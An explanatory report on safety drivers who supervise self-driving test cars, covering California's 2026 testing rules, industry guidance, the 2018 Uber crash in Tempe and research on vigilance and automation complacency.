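# Trade-offs between safety rules and human performance: the safety driver and similar requirements

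## What the rules require of a safety driver, and why that can conflict with human abilities

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, watches it drive and takes control when it fails. Developers employ safety drivers because prototype software makes mistakes that can kill people, and because regulators such as California's do not let a developer start testing an unproven car on public roads without a safety driver. Regulators and companies also call safety drivers test drivers, safety operators or human monitors. In other sectors, pilots similarly oversee autopilots, doctors check the output of diagnostic software, and officials review a program's proposed decisions. A human supervisor is anyone whom a rule requires to watch or check an automated system.

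A safety driver might start a shift at nine in the morning and not need to touch the brake before noon, because the car stops at red lights, waits for pedestrians and changes lanes smoothly. Then, at 40 miles per hour, the car fails to slow for a cyclist crossing two seconds ahead, and no alarm sounds. The car travels about 36 metres in two seconds at that speed, and hard braking on a dry road takes more than 20 of them. After three hours without having to intervene, the driver has at most about 16 metres in which to see the cyclist, realise that the car is not going to react, and get a foot to the pedal.

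How long a safety driver goes without having to intervene depends on the car. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, wrote in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) that Uber's test cars reportedly needed real help from the safety driver about once every 13 miles, while Google's project, now Waymo, had once reported 80,000 miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is about half an hour between interventions for the Uber driver and 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, for the Google driver.

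### Where the safety driver fits among the levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes by itself, but a human must supervise it constantly. An ordinary owner who does this is called a supervising driver. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the human must respond when it requests a takeover, which is a transfer of control from the automated system to the human. At Level 4, the car needs no human within its set conditions. If it cannot carry on, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means it ends the trip safely on its own, for instance by slowing to a stop.

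Many safety drivers sit in cars that their makers intend for Level 4. That level is a design goal, and nobody has yet shown that the prototypes meet it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also classifies test cars by their design goal. Under its *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 testing rules, a test car still counts as autonomous when someone on board is monitoring it and standing by to take over. The safety driver must therefore watch constantly, as at Level 2, in a car that its designers hope will need no one to watch it.

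In one respect, the safety driver's job is harder than the human's role at Level 3. A Level 3 system is supposed to ask for help, but a prototype may have a silent failure, which it does not announce, often because it has not detected anything wrong. The safety driver has to notice such a failure unaided. The time budget runs from the request or visible failure to the crash that would follow if nobody acted. The takeover time runs from the same moment to the human's first control action. To prevent the crash, the takeover time must be shorter than the time budget by enough for braking or steering to take effect.

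### What California and the industry ask for

The DMV announced its current rules on 28 April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). As Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without a driver before applying for commercial deployment, with 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

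During the first stage, the safety driver must sit in the driver's seat, hold the right class of licence, monitor the driving environment, supervise the vehicle and the automated system, and be able to take over at any time and act immediately. The manufacturer must certify to the California DMV that the driver is competent. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explained that the driver has to monitor what is happening around the car, how the steering and brakes are responding, and how the automated system reacts to its surroundings and carries out the driving.

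A January 2026 draft of the same rules, the DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), specified drivers' qualifications and training. Drivers had to have three years with a licence, no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. They had to learn the system's capabilities and limits from an experienced driver, behind the wheel, and practise recovering from hazardous situations. More ambitiously, the draft also required drivers to have "situational awareness" of the automated system and of the car in relation to its surroundings.

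An inspector can easily check most of these requirements, including the driver's licence, driving record, training certificate and presence in the seat. It is harder to check whether the driver would notice a silent failure in the third hour of an uneventful shift, and the definition doesn't specify a time limit for "immediately".

Each application to the California DMV must describe the company's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For driverless cars, the description must include the average and maximum delay on the link to a remote assistant, someone who advises the car from a distance. The DMV's list of required elements does not include how fast the person on board reacts. The January draft likewise required companies to describe how they assess fatigue in remote drivers, but its sections on safety drivers included only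 the usual limits on working hours for those in heavy trucks.

The 2026 rules also changed what companies report. Manufacturers used to report every disengagement, meaning any switch out of automated mode, including precautionary ones. The California DMV dropped this requirement because it found the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and it now asks only for reports of takeovers in response to a system malfunction or degradation. The criticism of the old figures seems fair, since a cautious driver who stepped in early made the car look worse. But the new figures count only the failures that a human caught, so they omit any that the driver missed and that ended harmlessly by luck.

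Industry guidance covers the working day in more detail. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* (J3018, 2019) covers road tests of prototypes with an "in-vehicle fallback test driver", SAE's name for the safety driver. It excludes Level 1 and 2 features, and therefore the drivers who supervise them. It also excludes remote test drivers, because SAE judged that too little was known about testing with them to offer even preliminary guidance.

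The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme linked to SAE, published a more practical manual in 2019, the *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight*. It is voluntary and applies to tests of Level 4 and 5 systems. The consortium divides the job into anticipating a failure and controlling the car during one. It advises companies to recruit people who are interested in new technology but not naively confident in it. Training starts in the classroom, moves to manual driving on a closed course and later includes fault injection, in which trainers put the car into situations it cannot handle so that trainees learn to intervene. The consortium rules out fault-injection evaluations on public roads.

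The baseline is a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving. Drivers may not use personal devices, eat or wear headphones. Companies should also either install a driver monitoring system, which uses cameras or sensors to detect whether a driver is attentive and warns them if not, or review recordings of the driver afterwards.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium cited no study for the two-hour interval, and it acknowledged that no definitive research existed on shift limits for safety drivers. It pointed instead to federal limits for other jobs: eight or nine hours of flight time for pilots, 10 hours for air traffic controllers, 11 for truck drivers, and 12 for train crews. Truck drivers spend those hours driving, so their limit is weak evidence about how long someone can effectively monitor a truck that drives itself.

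The consortium warned that as the technology improves and errors become rarer, test drivers must stay vigilant for longer periods. It advised companies to adjust breaks to the maturity of the system and to treat driver monitoring as more important over time. Yet it recommended a second person in the car only for early-stage testing, when frequent failures already help to keep the driver alert. That timing makes sense if the second person is there to watch the software, but less so if, as Templeton argued, a colleague also relieves boredom and can cover for the driver during a few seconds' rest.

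### Situation awareness

The phrase in the California draft comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Mica Endsley, an engineer, gave the standard account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what happens next. For example, a driver approaching a parked delivery van sees feet beneath it, understands that someone is walking round the front, and expects that person to step into her lane in about a second. Having her eyes on the road guarantees at most perception, which limits what a camera pointed at her face can establish.

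A safety driver needs all of that, and she also has to perceive whether the car has detected the feet, understand whether it has classed them as a person, and foresee whether it will brake. Ordinary drivers don't have this problem, because they know what they are about to do. The safety driver has to infer the car's next move, perhaps from a display, perhaps only from the fact that it has not slowed down yet. By the time its failure to slow is unmistakable, she has lost much of the time she had to react. If she braked whenever she was in doubt, the company would learn little about its software, and the drivers behind her would repeatedly have to respond to unexpected braking.

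### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial processes, described the underlying conflict in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". She argued that designers tend to see the human operator as the unreliable part of a plant, so they automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator is left with the remaining tasks and must also watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. Stepping in happens under abnormal conditions and takes more skill than routine running, but automation has removed the routine work that kept operators skilled. She concluded that operators of highly automated plants need more training than their predecessors.

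Her argument also applies to safety drivers, though the loss of manual skill matters less for them, because steering and braking are simple compared with running a chemical plant and most safety drivers presumably also drive outside work. But they get little practice at catching their particular car's failures, and they get less as the car improves. Software updates add to the problem, since a new version may fail in places where the old one did not. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium proposes a remedy close to Bainbridge's. Drivers take refresher courses on a closed track, with fault injection, to rehearse what they seldom do on the road.

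Training can preserve a driver's skill, but the driver must also be paying attention when that skill is needed. Psychologists describe a vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them. They also describe automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Templeton contrasted the safety driver's position with using ordinary cruise control, which keeps people alert because they have to make a correction every few miles. He suggested, without measurements to support it, that there may be a "valley of danger" where a car is good enough to make even professionals complacent but not good enough to go unsupervised.

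### Three forms of safety trade-off

A safety trade-off arises when a measure against one risk creates or increases another, called the countervailing risk. A rule that requires a human supervisor can do this by giving someone who could drive the job of watching instead, which people do badly. It can also lead designers to drop another protection because they expect the human to make up for it. Uber, for example, had left emergency braking to the safety driver in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

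The rule can also move the risk to someone else. A safety driver may take the legal blame for a software fault, and other road users are exposed to a test they never agreed to join. If the requirement delays a car that would be safer than human drivers, the delay harms people whom human drivers hit in the meantime. This argument recurs in disputes over whether robotaxis should have a safety driver.

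These forms require different evidence. Attention experiments can measure how much a supervisor's performance drops, but discovering that an engineer switched off a brake requires inspecting the design. Neither method will detect harm to people outside the test programme.

### Two questions to keep apart

A rule requiring a safety driver could make the whole system safer even if people perform worse when supervising than when driving.

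Suppose a car would crash 10 times per million miles if nobody intervened (its dangerous failure rate, λ), and its supervisor fails to prevent one in five of those crashes (a supervision failure probability, q, of 0.2). Someone who missed one in five dangerous situations while driving would be a very bad driver, but as a supervisor they would still reduce crashes from 10 to λ × q = 2 per million miles.

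A supervisor who only misses things cannot make the car less safe than it would be with no supervisor, because q cannot exceed 1. The requirement can do net harm only if something else goes wrong. The supervisor might cause crashes by grabbing the wheel when the car was driving safely. Engineers might become less careful because someone is watching, which would raise λ. Or the harm might fall on people whom the calculation leaves out.

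The answer also depends on what would happen without the rule. If the same car would otherwise drive with nobody in it, even a bored safety driver probably helps. Templeton proposed a stricter standard, that the car and safety driver together should be at least as safe as an ordinary human driver, who he said has about one injury crash per 2 million miles. The hypothetical car above would have four times that rate if each of its crashes injured someone. If the developer would otherwise keep the car on a test track until λ fell, the safety driver may be the reason an unready car is on the street, because having one makes the car look acceptable.

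## The 2018 Tempe crash: a test car whose protections all rested on its safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first fatal crash involving a test car controlled by driving software still in development. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had recorded its sensor data and the driver's face, so investigators could compare what the software detected with where she was looking.

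### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and the street lights were working. This timeline combines the software's log with the cabin video.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classed Herzberg | What the car or driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | Driver looks down |
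| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object, standing still or travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
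| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| About 1 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alarm sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Driver turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly for a right turn planned at the next junction.

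The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian. To predict where an object would go, it combined the object's recent positions with a goal typical of its class, so it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing. Even the right classification might not have helped immediately, because by default the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It would have had to infer from her movement that she was crossing.

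Uber called the one-second delay in braking "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The driver could take over, but the car did not alert her. Uber added the delay because it worried that the software could detect a hazard that wasn't there and brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

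The lost second probably mattered less than the four seconds before it, when the software had detected Herzberg but kept mispredicting her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 73 feet from her. Rough arithmetic suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because the software let braking build up slowly.

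For the driver, this was a silent failure until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car sounded an alert. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez had taken control three seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging. She could respond to an alert, but the one before the crash came far too late for her to act on.

### What an attentive driver could have done

The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. When the radar first detected her, the car was still coming out of a curve beneath an overpass, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site, just as she entered the lane beside it. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection, would have stopped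 short of her.

That estimate looks cautious. A stop from 44 mph takes about 70 feet at the braking force Tempe police measured on that road, and the car was still about 125 feet away two seconds before impact.

It is harder to establish whether a driver would have noticed a person in dark clothes at night. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer of similar height to Herzberg on the road under the same lighting, wearing dark clothes and with a bicycle. Another officer, driving the same car, could see her from 637 feet away, but was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The test is good evidence that Herzberg was visible, but weak evidence of how quickly an unprepared driver would have recognised the danger at 44 mph.

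Vasquez looked up about one second before the crash. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look away, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the speed limit there to cover about a third of a mile. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times.

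### How the other protections disappeared

Uber's software was a prototype, and nobody could have expected it to handle every pedestrian correctly. The company had also removed or neglected most of the safeguards that might have caught the software's mistakes.

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both worked when a person was driving and switched off when Uber's software took over. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

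Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, 2.3 seconds earlier than Uber's alarm, and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. If the driver did nothing, the car still avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a closed-course test with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

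Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in the passenger seat to log unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, it gave the logging to the driver, after installing a tablet that made it simpler. This let Uber run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training as the second person and moved to working alone on 25 October. A colleague beside her might have spotted Herzberg, and would probably have discouraged her from watching television. The NTSB pointed out that the driver now also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

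A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on using phones, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

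Uber's three weeks of driver training included closed-course exercises with dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, as Herzberg did. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. Uber therefore knew about the hazard, but its software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing there. The company also told drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which may shorten the movement needed to take over but doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone.

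Arizona also required less of Uber because its cars carried a safety driver. An order the governor signed less than three weeks before the crash required companies testing with nobody in the car to state in writing that the car could come to a safe stop on its own if the automation failed. Companies with a person on board did not have to submit anything, so Uber, which always had someone on board, filed no statement.

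### Seventy-three laps

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode since her training, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Marc Green, a critic of the NTSB's conclusions, counts 72 successful laps and the crash as the 73rd. A driver with that history has good reason to expect another uneventful lap. The NTSB judged Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

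Uber's car was not especially reliable, though. If Templeton's reported figure of 13 miles between interventions is right, a driver on this loop had to step in nearly once a lap on average. Perhaps few of those interventions seemed urgent. A driver can know that a car often needs help and still learn from experience that a few seconds of inattention do no harm.

Complacency also seems a better explanation than tiredness or lack of skill. The safety driver had been behind the wheel for about 45 minutes and had seven hours available for sleep the night before. Investigators ruled out fatigue, inexperience and poor knowledge of the system. They also ruled out impairment, though on weaker evidence, because a police drug-recognition expert examined her at the scene but nobody took a blood sample.

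### The official causes and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture led to three contributing failures: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also filled that role.

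Two other contributing causes were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, 380 feet away. The median also had a brick feature that looked like a path, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

Uber stopped testing the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and fitted a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. Before the crash, its drivers could go 4.5 hours before a required break.

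The engineers also changed the software. It now kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even if that would only soften an impact. They removed action suppression, and Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new, lower speeds. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a September 2018 version of the software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it already understood, so the result is weak evidence about how the new software would have handled other unexpected situations.

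The Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on during testing. Uber had solved the interference by changing the frequency of its own radars and working out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. The incompatibility was real, but the two companies fixed it within nine months once they had a reason to.

### The dispute over blame

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but wrote in the same report that research on monitoring automation for failures consistently finds that "humans are very poor at this task." Green, who has worked as an expert witness, finds the two positions hard to reconcile. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that investigators tend to blame the last person who could have prevented a crash. If closeness in time were the test, he says, Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure would qualify too. He also objects to "complacency"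 as an explanation because it locates the cause in the driver's head. He thinks Uber created the conditions for the crash and had far more time, knowledge and resources than Vasquez to prevent it.

This part of his argument is persuasive. But he also claims that looking away had no effect on the outcome, because very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been watching the road. That claim conflicts with the NTSB's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds and undermines his case against Uber. He says complacency also slows supervisors who are watching the road, which would leave Uber partly responsible. Yet he thinks many or most people driving ordinary cars would have hit her too, and if so, Uber's failure to deal with complacency can't have made much difference.

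Green also faults the car for not asking Vasquez to take over in time, as a Level 3 system should. Uber had not promised its drivers that the car would do this, although the alert earlier in the trip may have led her to expect another.

An obvious objection to Green is that Vasquez did more than let her mind wander. Uber banned phones in its cars, and her account had been streaming the show since 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that evening's drive cannot explain her choice. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. The NTSB called her 26.5-second look away a clear example of deliberate distraction.

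But a deliberate breach can also be predictable. Uber had caught 18 other drivers breaking the same ban, even though it seldom checked. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, made both points in a statement attached to the report. He wrote that Vasquez knew the rule, and he thought she broke it because 73 successful trips had made her complacent. He also saw complacency in Uber's managers, who had taken the second person out of the car when testing seemed to be going well.

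Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* that drivers predictably become complacent when they supervise a system that works most of the time, so firing one driver does not make the next one safer. He thought that fixing the software or turning the Volvo's emergency braking back on would not make testing safe either, because prototypes have defects. In his view, a company should not test on public roads unless it can consistently supply an alert driver who is able to react. He is right that emergency braking would not have made Uber's testing safe in general. But on Volvo's figures, it might well have saved Herzberg even if the driver had done no better, which is a strong reason not to make safety depend entirely on the driver.

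### The prosecution and the recommendations

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. In March 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

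The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system, despite having limited control over it, can similarly absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system and its builders.

Her term fits the legal outcome well, since prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat. It fits the last six seconds less well, because Vasquez had a working brake pedal and, if the NTSB is right, enough time to use it. But she had no control over the design that made her attention the main protection, and no say over the Volvo's automatic brakes or the decision to send her out alone.

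The NTSB issued six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads, and to evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how it monitors drivers' attention. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and to have a group of experts review each application before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety.

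Pennsylvania had already issued guidance in July 2018, which officials said the crash had significantly influenced. The state asked companies testing above 25 mph to put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone driver enhanced training. The guidance was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for permits.

The NTSB's page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to the motor vehicle administrators as closed in December 2020 and the one to Uber as closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving division, without giving the terms of either closure. It lists no closing date for the two recommendations to NHTSA or the two to Arizona, and it describes the federal self-assessments as still voluntary, with no evaluation by NHTSA.

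## Why attention fades when the automation works well

The NTSB attributed Vasquez's distraction to automation complacency, which is one of several ways supervisors lose attention. Psychologists have mostly studied these separately. Some supervisors even look straight at a hazard and fail to act because they expect the machine to deal with it.

### Watching for something that seldom happens

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. They had extensive training and good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step.

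The accuracy of Mackworth's observers fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind. Later experiments repeatedly confirmed this decline, known as the vigilance decrement. It was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A safety driver who takes a break every two hours, as the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium advises, would therefore spend most of the time between breaks at the lower level of vigilance.

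A 10 per cent loss is modest, though, and can't explain why a driver would stop looking at the road altogether. Driving is also much more complex than watching a dial, and laboratory results on complex tasks conflict. In some experiments, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals showed little or no decrement over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. In another, people who monitored three displays got worse from the first signal. The National Academies could not reconcile these results, so nobody can use the clock test to estimate the size of the decrement in a car.

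Researchers use signal detection theory to separate two reasons people miss signals. An observer may be less able to tell a signal from its background (lower sensitivity, d′) or may need stronger evidence before reporting one (a higher response criterion, β). In many vigilance studies, sensitivity stayed the same and the criterion rose, perhaps because observers learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events.

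For an observer who wants to keep the average cost of errors as low as possible, the best criterion is:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Here p is the probability that a signal is present. The observer should report a signal only if the evidence is at least β times as likely with a signal as without one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 1 when half of all cases contain a signal, and 24 when 4 per cent do. In the standard model, an observer with a sensitivity of 2 would miss 16 per cent of signals in the first situation and 72 per cent in the second, with no change in eyesight or effort.

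A safety driver's miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually means a needless stop. That difference should keep her criterion for intervening low. But she notices every needless intervention, while most of her misses end harmlessly, so experience may raise the criterion.

### Rare hazards on the road

The same problem appears in tasks that don't involve watching for long periods. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people who search a series of images become disturbingly inaccurate when the target is seldom there. The study was motivated by searches for knives in luggage and tumours in breast scans. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes this prevalence effect in a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more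 than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether drivers miss more road hazards when hazards are rare. They showed 16 licensed drivers third-of-a-second dashcam clips and asked whether each one showed anything that required a response, such as a pedestrian or a car braking suddenly. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and 20 of 500 in the other. The drivers missed hazards at more than twice the rate when they were rare.

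One objection is that these misses are slips that people would correct if they could. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that they miss fewer if they can correct their answers. Kosovicheva and colleagues therefore let another group change each answer before moving on, but people still missed rare hazards more often. Another group saw hazards in 10 per cent or 1 per cent of clips. Misses rose as hazards became rarer, even among people the researchers had told about the effect.

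The effect also occurs when hazards are seriously dangerous. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, viewers reported dangerous hazards more often than mild ones, but at every level of danger they reported a smaller share when hazards were rare. In both road studies, the effect depended heavily on viewers learning after each clip whether they had been right. A safety driver gets similar feedback all day, because each time a situation worries her, she soon sees whether the car handles it.

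These viewers had no car to control and saw far less of each scene than a driver would, so their miss rates do not apply to real driving, though the direction of the effect probably does. Even in the 1 per cent condition, hazards were far more frequent than the failures a safety driver meets, especially in a car that goes thousands of miles between failures.

### Growing trust

A person searching luggage for knives has to do the work themselves, whereas a supervisor of an automated system can leave it to the machine.

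Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied the consequences with a simulated cockpit. Each of 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each one that the program missed. For some participants the program always corrected 14 of the 16, for others always 9, and for the rest it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

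Participants whose program kept changing in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of its misses. Those whose program performed consistently caught far fewer, and to the researchers' surprise it made no significant difference whether the program consistently caught 9 malfunctions or 14. In this range, people seem to have become complacent because the program was predictable, even when it performed poorly. The researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes. Participants who had worked with the consistent program then improved, but they never caught up with the others.

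*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with this simulation and 40 people. The gap in failure detection between consistent and varying automation was substantial after about 20 minutes. But when people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the program was.

That last result looks reassuring for safety drivers, whose main task is to watch. It also suggests that the complacency was partly a sensible use of limited attention. The researchers had told participants to supervise the program but to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so those who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions.

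However, the participants in the 1992 experiment had either two or seven failures to catch every ten minutes, which is often enough to hold a person's attention. Even Uber's test cars, at their reported rate, needed help only about once every half hour. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that people cannot overcome it with simple practice.

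### Eyes and mind elsewhere

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed how quickly attention can fade in a real car. On a test track, 30 Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car by itself for half an hour, mostly at 70 km/h. The researchers told them to supervise the car and not to use their phones.

All of the drivers looked away from the road at least once for more than two seconds, which is longer than researchers usually consider safe. Eleven looked away, or closed their eyes, for more than eight seconds. One driver fell asleep and was still asleep when an obstacle appeared. The longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds, during which the driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel.

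Attention can therefore fade even without a phone or a television to compete for it. The result also makes the cockpit experiments less reassuring about safety drivers. As in those experiments, supervising was almost the only task, but here nothing went wrong for half an hour.

Researchers have found both lost and preserved attention among supervising drivers on public roads. Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that US insurers fund, and colleagues there and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent partly automated cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Their paper, "Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial" (2021), reports that volunteers with a Volvo that helped to steer were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The sample was small, but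 growing trust would produce this change over time.

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT were more optimistic in "Human Side of Tesla Autopilot" (2019). They examined nearly 19,000 disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and concluded that drivers generally stayed alert enough to deal with difficult situations. But in 2021 Alberto Morando and colleagues, also at MIT, found that Tesla drivers looked at the road less just before they switched Autopilot off than just after.

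The two MIT findings are compatible. An owner may look away when the road seems easy and look back when it gets complicated. This works for hazards the driver can anticipate, and a system that makes frequent mistakes regularly reminds the driver to watch the road. It works badly when the system fails without warning on a road that looks easy, as happened in Tempe.

Some owners describe their own lapses. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a driver who, because of music or a phone call, forgot to nudge the steering wheel, which the car uses to check attention. The car beeped and then switched the automation off.

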